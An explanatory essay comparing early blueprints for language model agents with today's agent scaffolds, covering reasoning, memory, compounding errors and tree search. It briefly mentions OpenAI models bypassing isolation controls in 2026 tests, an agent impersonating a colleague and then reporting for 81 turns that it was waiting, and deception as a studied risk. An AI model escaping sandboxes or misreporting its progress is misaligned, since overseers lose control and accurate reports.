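# Early blueprints for language model agents compared with what was actually built

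## Language models and agents: the concepts the comparison needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A language model agent is a larger system that contains one. The model selects an action, a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Between 2019 and 2021, when language models could do little more than continue a text, several writers described how to turn one into an agent. These blueprints proposed parts such as search over imagined futures, written reasoning, training by reward, tools, memory and a division of labour among many model calls. Working agents are now common enough to check the blueprints against them part by part. Each proposed part has one of four outcomes: engineers kept it as a separate component, the trained model took over its function, engineers used a different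 method instead, or nobody has built it yet.

### What a language model does

A prompt is the text given to a model. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model on the result. It repeats this process a hundred or more times to produce a paragraph.

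The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers inside the network. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the token that actually followed in existing text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The prompt can still vary, but its size is limited. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) of OpenAI defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Text outside the window doesn't affect the output unless training left some trace of it in the weights.

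OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, it could continue in a matching style for a page or more. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, and that results on technical subjects could be poor. It also listed typical failures, including repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. With a suitable prompt, GPT-2 could answer questions or summarise an article, though less well than specialised systems.

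GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion weights and a context window of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words of English. It was new in how users could give it a task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically placed between 10 and 100 solved examples in the prompt, added one unsolved case and let the model continue, without changing any weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The same method worked, to varying degrees, for translation, unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that this ability to pick up a task from the prompt came from the model's size, since the architecture was old and simple, and that engineers could plug such models into larger systems to supply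 an understanding of language and the world. The blueprints started from a similar expectation.

GPT-3 was a long way from an agent. It kept nothing from one call to the next, so users had to paste any earlier exchange they wanted it to consider into the new prompt, within the 2,048-token limit. Its output lost coherence and contradicted itself over long passages. The model also had no goal beyond producing a likely continuation. Brown and colleagues noted that their training objective weighted every token equally, regardless of which predictions mattered most, and suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking "goal-directed actions". They named fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as one remedy. GPT-3 alone also had no way to act, because nothing executed the shell commands it wrote.

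Far stronger models have the same limits when they run alone. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) say in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model becomes an agent only when surrounding software gives it, at a minimum, memory across calls and tools to act with.

### The agent loop

That surrounding software is the scaffold; many engineers now call it the harness. Its core is a loop of five steps:

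1. **Task.** The scaffold puts the user's request into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. **Model output.** The model produces text, which contains either a final answer or a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format for some operation.
3. **Tool call.** The scaffold executes the operation, for example a web search or a shell command.
4. **Result returned.** The scaffold appends the result to the prompt.
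5. **Repeat.** The model runs again on the longer prompt. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a short example of its coding agent, Claude Code, at work. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for the file auth.ts. Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. The model first outputs a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs it and adds the results, which list three failures, to the prompt. Next the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the scaffold copies both into the prompt. The model's third output contains an edit to auth.ts and a command to run the tests again, and all three now pass. Its fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the scaffold stops.

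The model produced only four pieces of text in this job. The scaffold read the files, changed the code and ran the tests, and it could also have blocked a command or prompted the user for permission. A programmer can also cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have ended this run before the edit.

An agent remembers earlier steps of a task because the scaffold resends them to the model. In the design that Bolin describes, each call includes the full history of messages, tool calls and results. If every turn adds *k* tokens, the scaffold sends *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* turns, so the total grows with the square of the number of turns. After 100 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the scaffold has sent about 5 million. Providers avoid repeating some of the computation by storing it for the part of the prompt that has not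 changed. The context window can still fill up, and the usual response is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Code that compaction can lose instructions from early in a conversation.

### Changing the weights and changing the scaffold

An engineer who wants a better agent can train the model further or rewrite the program around it. Reinforcement learning has become central to this training. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the outputs that led to high scores more probable. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell better results from worse ones, such as a test suite or a known answer, whereas next-token training needs existing text to imitate.

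An engineer can change the scaffold without changing the model's weights, by rewriting the instructions, adding a tool or altering what stays in the prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, another word for the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues define the harness as excluding the weights, the training data and the thing the agent works on, such as a company's code. Because engineers revise scaffolds much more often than laboratories retrain models, *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) could hold one model constant across 35 scaffold releases and attribute the differences in quality to the scaffold.

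In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) changed both the scaffold and the weights of one system, which had to read the facts of a Chinese criminal case and pick the right charge out of 191. An automated process first revised the scaffold of an agent that used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0%, where it levelled off. Reinforcement learning on the weights then raised it to 70.1%. The experiment illustrates both kinds of change clearly, but it is weak evidence about which helps more. The three conditions that Hebbar and colleagues compared did not include weight training alone, and they report that they scored the training attempts on the test cases, so 70.1% is probably an overestimate.

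The border between the model and its scaffold also moves. Laboratories now train some models with a particular scaffold in place, so the weights adapt to it. In *harness distillation*, engineers go further and remove a specialised scaffold after training the model inside it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites one such method, Harness-Zero, that kept over 80% of the behaviours that had depended on the scaffold. The verdict "absorbed" refers to this process, in which a component can disappear from the program because the model has learned to do its work.

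### Why long tasks are hard

A task with many steps is more likely to fail than any one of its steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nothing later repairs an error, so a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*^*n*. For twenty steps, this is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, when each step has a 95% chance of success, and 0.99^20, or about 0.82, when each has a 99% chance.

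| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps at which success drops below one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.006 | 14 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 693 |

The last column comes from solving *p*^*n* = *s* for *n*, which gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*, here with *s* = 0.5. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to answer the familiar pessimistic argument that errors compound over long tasks. They accept that errors compound, but show that small improvements in accuracy per step do too. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single questions, yet it makes the feasible length of a task about ten times greater.

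Real agents violate the assumptions in more than one direction. Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning. On each turn, the model looked up a number for a given word and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, later answers got worse, which suggests that a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect.

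Data on more realistic tasks suggest the opposite, that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a human expert would need and found that a constant failure rate per minute fitted results from the research organisation METR reasonably well. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance on a one-hour task has a 25% chance on a two-hour task. Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*). The failure rate is constant if *k* = 1 and falls over time if *k* is smaller. Estimates of *k* for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate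 for humans was about 0.37. With *k* = 0.6, an agent with a 50% chance on a one-hour task has about a 35% chance on a two-hour task.

The two results can both be true. Sinha and colleagues followed one repeated operation within a run, while Hamilton compared success across many kinds of tasks. Ord had noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling average rate even when the rate for each task is constant. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes independent compounding as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right.

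The assumption about repair matters most for the design of agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) replaces *p*^*n* with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if contaminated runs never recover, compared with about six in ten if they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step. These probabilities are illustrative and were not measured on a real agent, but they show how much a modest ability to notice and undo mistakes can help.

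Agents often fail to act on evidence that they have made an error. Wang and colleagues retell an example from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In their sample of 95 failed runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover. A language model also did the annotation, so the percentages are best read as a description of how failures unfold.

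Much of what the blueprints proposed can be read as an attack on this arithmetic: make each step more reliable, catch errors before they spread, or split the task so that one error spoils less of it. The main dates, from GPT-2 to the present, are these:

- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI researchers publish the GPT-3 paper.
- **October 2022:** Researchers publish ReAct, a loop that alternates written reasoning with tool calls.
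- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length in writing.
- **February 2025:** Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI releases the Codex command-line agent.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI models bypass isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests.

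## What was proposed between 2019 and 2021

Leo Gao published the most complete list of parts for a language model agent in August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper. His essay, "Building AGI Using Language Models", describes how to turn a text predictor into a rough version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do. Gao presented the design as a thought experiment. GPT-3 predicted real events too poorly for anyone to build it at the time, but he thought it had a real chance of working with larger models. He meant the essay partly as a warning.

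The design supplies the goal and the memory that GPT-3 lacked. It has nine parts:

- a world model: the language model, predicting in words what would follow from an event
- a goal, written as a sentence, such as getting as many paperclips as possible
- a source of options: the language model, continuing a list of things one could do in a given situation
- an estimate of results: the language model, answering how many paperclips a series of actions would bring in
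- a tree search, which uses the options and estimates to choose an action
- a way to split the chosen action into smaller steps, again with the language model
- a memory: a text summary of what the agent has observed, which the model rewrites and prunes to make room
- an input module that turns images, screenshots and web pages into text
- an output module that turns decisions into code, shell commands or keypresses

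One language model does most of these jobs, with a different prompt for each. The tree search comes from game-playing programs. Gao suggested fine-tuning the model or steering it with a smaller one if prompts alone proved unreliable. He spent little time on input and output because he expected that many methods would work.

### Why better prediction should require a world model

The whole design depends on the first part. A model trained only to continue text would have to know what happens when somebody spends $100 on paperclips. Gao's reason for expecting this starts from the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a text of *N* tokens,

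*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit per token, and at one quarter the loss is 2 bits. On average, no predictor can do better than the entropy of the text, *H*, which is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The loss is therefore *H* + *D*, where *D* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and equals zero only when they match.

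A model with *D* = 0 would write text that nobody could tell from human writing. Gao argued that training fixes common errors first. Spelling and grammar affect almost every sentence, while a contradiction or a mistake about cause and effect changes the probabilities only slightly and in few places. Once the common errors are gone, the model can reduce its loss further only by avoiding the rare ones, which requires knowledge of how the world works. In Gao's illustration, which used made-up proportions, stringing plausible words together closes half the gap to perfect prediction, grammar closes half of what remains, staying on topic closes half of the rest, and logical consistency closes half again. Logical consistency therefore accounts for only a sixteenth of the original gap, so a small drop in the average loss could reflect a large gain in reasoning.

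Gwern Branwen made the same argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, using rough figures for a model's loss in bits per character. Guessing at random gives a loss of 8 bits. Knowing how often each letter occurs lowers it to about 5, and knowing which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Between 1 and 2 bits, samples sound human for a few sentences. Human loss is about 0.7 bits. Branwen illustrated how little the last errors add to the loss with a sentence about a woman called Janelle who eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random adds one bit of loss over the sentence's 73 characters, or about 0.014 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the error.

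This argument is stronger for a perfect predictor than for any model that a laboratory can train. Gao named the step from larger models to better world models as his biggest assumption and the one most likely to be wrong. Given GPT-3, he thought someone would most likely train models whose loss came close to the entropy of text, but nobody knew how close they would have to come before the world model was good enough for planning. Branwen listed ways the argument could fail in practice: there might not be enough text in existence to teach the rare cases, a model might keep storing facts without ever learning the rules behind them, or the architecture might stop improving while its performance was still poor.

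*D* in the formula is an average, so a model can lower it by learning more names and dates as well as by learning to reason. A falling loss curve can't show which of these happened, and specialists still disagreed about it a year later. In *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2021) wrote that language models could produce coherent text even though they lacked internal models of the world, and based their own proposal on that view.

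### Splitting the work

Gao's design is a single agent with a single goal. K. Eric Drexler had argued against that picture in "Reframing Superintelligence", a book-length report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Drexler described a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation, whereas much of the existing literature treated a very capable AI as one mind with aims of its own. An encyclopedia entry, *Comprehensive AI services*, quotes his view that agents are "a class of service-providing products" and that progress in AI doesn't depend on them.

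The reasoning goes through research itself. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop that January, started from the observation that research and development is a bundle of tasks. AI can automate tasks, so it can eventually automate the development of more AI. A system that can produce a new service whenever somebody needs one already has general intelligence, even if no single component can do everything. The report's main parts are:

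- services that each do a narrow task, some of them trained by reinforcement learning
- services that develop other services
- broader systems that match a task to a suitable service and coordinate the results
- models that predict what people would approve of
- competing critics that look for flaws in a proposed solution

Drexler's slides label the framework "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thought AI development already looked like this and that developers would be safer if they kept it that way. Language models play no special role in the design because the report came too early.

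Ought also ran a research programme on division of labour with human participants. Its *Factored Cognition* asks whether people can solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who don't know the overall problem. In Ought's thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes, a computer and up to 100 assistants. The assistants are equally capable and motivated copies of that person, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. With one level of help, the group puts in about 25 hours of work. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, 10,101 workers put in about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although no one works for longer than 15 minutes. The extra hours are useful only if the problem splits into pieces that make sense on their own, and Ought wanted to find out how many problems can be split this way.

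The proposed system needs a way to break a question into parts, workers who answer the parts, a way to combine the answers, and a model that learns to imitate the workers. The purpose of the programme was to produce that model. Machine learning needs examples, and people mostly think without leaving a record. If they work in small explicit steps, a laboratory can record the steps, train a model to reproduce them and apply the model repeatedly. The researcher Paul Christiano had proposed this as a way to get trustworthy help with problems too hard for a person to judge directly. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought built software for splitting questions, had participants take turns on programming puzzles, and tested whether people could evaluate arguments about film reviews one step at a time. This blueprint had the most experimental work behind it, but the evidence was still limited. Kenton, Everitt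 and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, noted that researchers had tried Christiano's method and related methods only in toy domains.

The most detailed forecast arrived on 6 August 2021. Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, told the story of AI from 2022 to 2026 year by year. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He wanted to get away from abstract debate about timelines, and he thought that writing in the order of events would stop him from arranging the story around an ending. The post originally carried the subtitle "Daniel's median future", so it is fair to treat it as a prediction, though Kokotajlo also expected reality to depart from it quickly. The agents in the story have these parts:

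- a very large model trained on text and images, then fine-tuned to answer questions or hold a conversation
- libraries of reusable prompts
- bureaucracies, his word for programs that combine many model calls with different roles
- notes-to-self, text that each call writes for the next one to read
- reinforcement learning on the whole system, including the links between its parts
- online learning, meaning that the system keeps learning while in use

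A user might ask such a system for a USB stick. One bureaucracy would interpret the request and start a smaller one for shopping, which would search the web, compare prices and reviews, and place the order. In the story, people dream of this in 2022, but most such products don't work in 2023. The models' notes to themselves disappoint in 2024 because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish. By 2025, developers care more about letting models run longer before they answer than about making them bigger. They also train whole bureaucracies by reinforcement learning, first on the board game Diplomacy, and in 2026 this makes assistants useful for serious work.

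*What 2026 looks like* is the only blueprint that names the parts that would fail at first, and the only one that gives dates for the failures. It is therefore easier to check than Gao's essay, which has no schedule. Kokotajlo later graded his own forecast in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

### Better prompts, and a model as a reference source

Some researchers had more modest aims. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021), Reynolds and McDonell argued that users were getting poor results from GPT-3 because their prompts were badly written. The GPT-3 paper had described the model as learning from the solved examples in its prompt. Reynolds and McDonell thought the examples mostly indicated which of the model's existing abilities to use, and that a well-written sentence could do the same.

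Reynolds and McDonell tested this on translation from French to English, scoring the output by its overlap with human translations. With a model of about 13 billion weights, the plain prompt from the GPT-3 paper scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. A prompt with little more than the names of the two languages and a colon scored 33.3 without examples. Adding one example lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. With a smaller model, the colon prompt scored 23.5 without examples, below the plain prompt's 25.1 with ten. The 64-example score from the original paper was the highest on both models. Reynolds and McDonell had money for only one task, and they called the work exploratory.

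Their suggestions amount to a small kit for controlling a model through text:

- a prompt that leaves the wanted output as the only natural continuation
- reasoning in writing before the answer
- a metaprompt, a general opening that the model itself extends into instructions for the question at hand
- a template with blanks, which keeps the model from wandering off
- a stopping rule, by which a program watches how probable the model finds a phrase such as "Thus, the correct answer is" and inserts it when the probability peaks

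Reynolds and McDonell's paper recommends a way to use a model and reports one experiment, but it doesn't describe an agent. It belongs among the blueprints because later agents needed the same things, especially written reasoning and a way to keep that reasoning on task. Reynolds and McDonell warned that a model could stray from its task whenever its own output became part of its prompt. Six months later, Kokotajlo's story presented this as the main weakness of notes-to-self.

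Wray, Kirk and Laird reversed Gao's arrangement. Gao had put the language model at the centre and added a program around it. They began with a cognitive architecture, a program with separate mechanisms for memory, reasoning and learning, and wanted the language model as something for it to consult. Their example was Rosie, an agent that controls robots and learns new tasks from a human instructor. Teaching it was tedious because the instructor had to explain everything. GPT-3 seemed to know a great deal about homes, offices and warehouses, and might spare the instructor some of the work. They proposed six steps:

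1. The agent notices that it lacks some piece of knowledge and decides whether a language model is likely to have it.
2. It builds a prompt, either from a template or from similar cases that it already knows.
3. It converts the reply into its own internal format.
4. It tests the reply.
5. It stores what passes the test in its memory.
6. It uses the knowledge and corrects it with experience.

A seventh part, the usage model, keeps track of which questions and prompts work with which language model.

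The paper's examples show why step 4 is there. Wray and colleagues gave RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, a sentence about what a bay is used for. It produced navigation, fishing and shipping. When they put "warehouse robot" in front of the same sentence, it produced storage, loading and maintenance. GPT-3 continued the same passage about warehouse staff in four different ways, and Wray and colleagues judged two of these probably wrong. At first, they planned to have a person check the answers. The paper is a research plan. They had not yet connected a language model to Rosie, and they knew of nobody who had connected one to a full cognitive agent.

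### The forecast that scale would be enough

Everyone discussed so far assumed that somebody would have to design the missing parts. Branwen forecast the opposite in an essay from the weeks after GPT-3's release. According to the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers need to find only one architecture that keeps improving with size, then train larger versions of it on more varied data. Complex behaviour would then appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so many different problems.

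Arithmetic shows how this might happen. A small network can lower its loss by memorising sums that occur in its training text, and memorising a few thousand may take up no more room than learning to add. But it can't memorise every sum on the internet. With enough data, the rule for addition takes up less room than the list of sums, and training favours the rule. Branwen expected the same to happen with reasoning and with learning from examples. *The Scaling Hypothesis* contrasts this with the approach it attributes to DeepMind, where researchers would rebuild the functions of a mammalian brain module by module and enlarge each module after finding the right algorithm. This is an outsider's account of a competitor, so it is better evidence of the disagreement than of how DeepMind worked.

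The hypothesis came with a formula that Brown and colleagues had fitted to GPT-3's loss, 2.57 × *C*^−0.048, where *C* is the computation spent on training, measured in petaflop/s-days (days of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about a tenth, so a thousand times as much would give 1.24. Branwen didn't know what a model with that loss would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did. The hypothesis's main weakness as a forecast of agent design is that it predicts the loss quite precisely but not which abilities will come with it, or in what order.

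It was also closer to the blueprints than it first appears. Gao relied on scale for his world model and added parts only for what he thought a predictor would lack. Branwen imagined a huge model as the backbone of a system that plans and learns by reinforcement on thousands of tasks at once, including coding. A note added to the page in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes". The main disagreement is over how many of the functions a designer has to supply.

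### The blueprints side by side

*Alignment of Language Agents*, from March 2021, defines a language agent as a machine learning system that acts only by producing text, so GPT-3 qualifies without tools or a loop. Kenton and colleagues examine what goes wrong when designers specify the wrong objective or choose the wrong data, with deception and manipulation among the possible results. They acknowledge that the definition's boundary is not sharp, since anyone could connect the text output to physical machinery. They discuss how future systems might behave but propose no architecture.

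In the table below, "central" marks a part the proposal depends on, "included" marks a part it lists or describes, and "aside" marks a part it mentions only in passing.

| Blueprint | Search over futures | Written reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Tools | Memory | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, January 2019 | – | – | included | – | – | central |
| Ought, from 2018 | – | included | – | – | – | central |
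| Gao, August 2020 | central | – | – | included | included | included |
| *The Scaling Hypothesis*, 2020 | aside | – | aside | – | – | – |
| Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021 | – | central | – | – | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | – | included | central | included | included | central |
| Wray and colleagues, September 2021 | – | – | – | included | central | – |

Some entries are debatable. For example, the table counts a call to one of Drexler's services as division of labour, though it looks a lot like a tool call. Kokotajlo covers five of the six columns, more than Gao, but Gao says much more about how the parts of his proposal fit together.

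Division of labour appears in four rows of the table, and tree search is central to only one. Those four rows are not independent, because these writers read each other. Reynolds and McDonell cite Gao's essay for the claim that predicting language requires a model of people and the physical world, and Ought was developing Christiano's idea. Nobody's central proposal was to reward a model for written reasoning that leads to correct answers, a gap that matters for what came later. Kokotajlo came closest, with notes-to-self in one year and reinforcement learning on the whole system in the next.

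### What earns each verdict

A proposed part counts as *kept* if the capable agents of late 2026 still have it as a separate component. Engineers sometimes leave a component in place after it has stopped helping, so an ablation shows whether a part helps more reliably than its presence in a product does. In an ablation, researchers remove one component, hold everything else constant and measure how much worse the system gets.

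Calling a part *absorbed* requires evidence that the trained model performs the part's function without help from the scaffold, and that restoring the old component adds little. Harness distillation, as in Harness-Zero, is an example that qualifies. The scaling hypothesis predicts that most parts will be absorbed, but absorption doesn't prove the hypothesis, because a laboratory may have deliberately trained the model for that function, which is also a design decision.

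A component is *bypassed* when agents succeed by a different route and no longer need its function. For example, an agent has little need to predict the result of a software change if it can try the change in a copy and throw the copy away if it fails. A component for predicting results has then been bypassed. This verdict requires an identifiable working substitute. If there is none, and agents still fail at tasks that need the function, the component is *not yet built*, even if a prototype works only in its own demonstration.

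Absorbed and bypassed are the hardest categories to tell apart. If a model writes down several plans, estimates how each would turn out and picks one, it is doing in text what Gao wanted a search program to do, so the search has been absorbed. If it writes one good plan straight away, the search looks bypassed, but the network may have compared alternatives internally. Only experiments on the model's internal computations could show whether it did.

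Each verdict applies to part of a proposal, and what it implies about the author depends on what he claimed. If engineers bypassed something Kokotajlo predicted, he was wrong. Gao said only that his design might work, and if engineers built something else, that doesn't show it couldn't. Drexler made a recommendation, which could be good advice even if every laboratory ignored it.

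## Planning by searching imagined futures

Tree search is central to Gao's design because he expected a language model to answer poorly if asked directly which action would lead to the most paperclips, since it would have to weigh too many possible consequences in one reply. His planner instead asks the model many smaller questions about possible actions and their results, and combines the answers with Monte Carlo tree search.

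### How the planner works

*Building AGI Using Language Models* outlines the method but gives no worked example, so the example here uses invented numbers. An agent has $100 and the goal of getting as many paperclips as possible.

1. The program describes the situation in a prompt and starts a list of things one could do. The model continues the list with, say, five actions.
2. The program picks one action, and the model predicts the situation that would follow.
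3. The program repeats both steps until it has an imagined sequence of six actions, called a rollout.
4. The model estimates how many paperclips the agent would have at the end.
5. The program adds this number to a running average for each action in the sequence, then begins another rollout.
6. When the budget runs out, the agent takes the first action with the best average.

The average in step 5 is the estimated value of taking action *a* in situation *s*:

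*Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1/*N*(*s*, *a*)) Σ *G*ᵢ,

where *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of rollouts in which the agent takes *a* in *s*, and *G*ᵢ is the return of the *i*-th one, here its final number of paperclips.

Five actions at each of six steps give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences. Many share their opening moves, but a complete tree would still need 19,530 predictions, each of them a call to the model. Monte Carlo tree search examines only a small part of the tree and needs a rule for choosing which part. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, used the standard one, which picks the action with the highest value of

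*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *w* √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*N*(*s*) is the number of rollouts that have passed through *s*, and *w* is a constant. The square root acts as a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. With *w* = 5 and returns in thousands of paperclips, the position after 20 rollouts might be:

| First action | Rollouts | Average return | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheapest listing online | 8 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
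| Ask a wholesaler for a quote | 5 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| Ask companies for free samples | 3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Buy wire and bend it | 2 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Invest the money first | 2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |

The next rollout starts with the wholesaler, even though the online listing has the better average. If that rollout yields only 2,500 paperclips, the wholesaler's average drops to 5.0 and its total to 8.6, and the search goes back to the online listing.

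### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose each of the five actions would really bring in 5,000 paperclips, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1,000. The highest of the five estimates will be about 6,160 on average. In general, E[max *Q̂*(*a*)] ≥ max E[*Q̂*(*a*)], where *Q̂* is the noisy estimate, because an action can have the highest estimate partly through error. The problem gets worse with more candidates. With one such estimate for each of the 15,625 sequences, the highest would average almost 9,000.

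Averaging a hundred independent rollouts per action would reduce random error, cutting the standard deviation from 1,000 to 100, but it would not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model wrongly predicts that an online seller offering a million paperclips for $100 will deliver them, every rollout that buys from that seller repeats the mistake, and the search chooses the seller because of it. A larger search is also more likely to reach the cases where the model's predictions are most wrong.

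Errors also compound over a rollout. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, all six predictions are right only about 74% of the time. So the planner needs nearly exact predictions or a way to correct them from outside the model.

### Proof search, where the predictions are exact

In formal mathematics, predictions are exact. In September 2020, a month after Gao's essay, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) presented GPT-f, an OpenAI language model that searches for proofs in the language Metamath. A program can check every step of a Metamath proof.

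GPT-f works backwards from the statement it has to prove. The model proposes 32 steps that might establish the goal. The checker rejects the invalid ones, and each valid step replaces the goal with simpler subgoals. The program then moves to the open subgoal ranked highest by the model's probabilities and repeats the process, up to 128 times in the standard set-up. As in Gao's planner, the model suggests the options, but here the checker determines what follows from them, without error.

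Polu and Sutskever also trained the model to estimate whether a search would prove a given goal, and used this estimate to decide where to search next. Two rounds of searching and retraining raised the share of validation theorems proved by a model with 700 million weights from 42.6% to 47.2%. Retraining on the newly found proofs alone gave 43.2%, so the learned estimate added about four points. Pre-training on web text and mathematics had added more, raising the same model's score from 31.6% to 42.6%. With a larger search budget, increasing the attempts per theorem from 2 to 32 raised the score from 42.9% to 56.5%. On the final test set, GPT-f proved 56.2% of theorems, compared with 21.2% for the previous best system.

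### Searching through written steps and real actions

By 2023 GPT-4 was good enough for researchers to try tree search outside formal mathematics. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested tree search on the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The program then uses a separate prompt to have GPT-4 rate whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It keeps the five best candidates and continues until one number is left.

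This method solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games. GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass, and about 60% of those attempts had already failed by the end of the first equation. This comparison overstates the tree's advantage, because a tree uses far more computation than a single pass. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 separate attempts at each game and counted a success if any of them was right, it solved 49%, which cuts the tree's lead from 70 percentage points to 25. The 100 attempts cost $0.47 per game and the tree cost $0.74.

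Swapping in a weaker model showed that proposing equations mattered more than judging them. The system solved 64% of games when GPT-4 proposed equations and GPT-3.5 judged them, but only 31% with the roles reversed. On small crosswords, the search got 60% of words right, compared with 16% for single-pass reasoning, and completed 4 of 20 puzzles. The judging step sometimes threw away correct answers. For example, GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete word, for a misspelling of "agenda". On school mathematics problems, which GPT-4 already handled well, the search raised accuracy only from 86% to 90%.

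In a number puzzle, arithmetic determines the result of each move. RAP, also from 2023, came closer to Gao's planner because it used one language model both to choose actions and to predict their results inside a Monte Carlo tree search. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, reports that RAP with a 33-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4's single-pass reasoning on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. That supports Gao's idea in a world with a few fixed rules, but a shopping website is much harder to predict.

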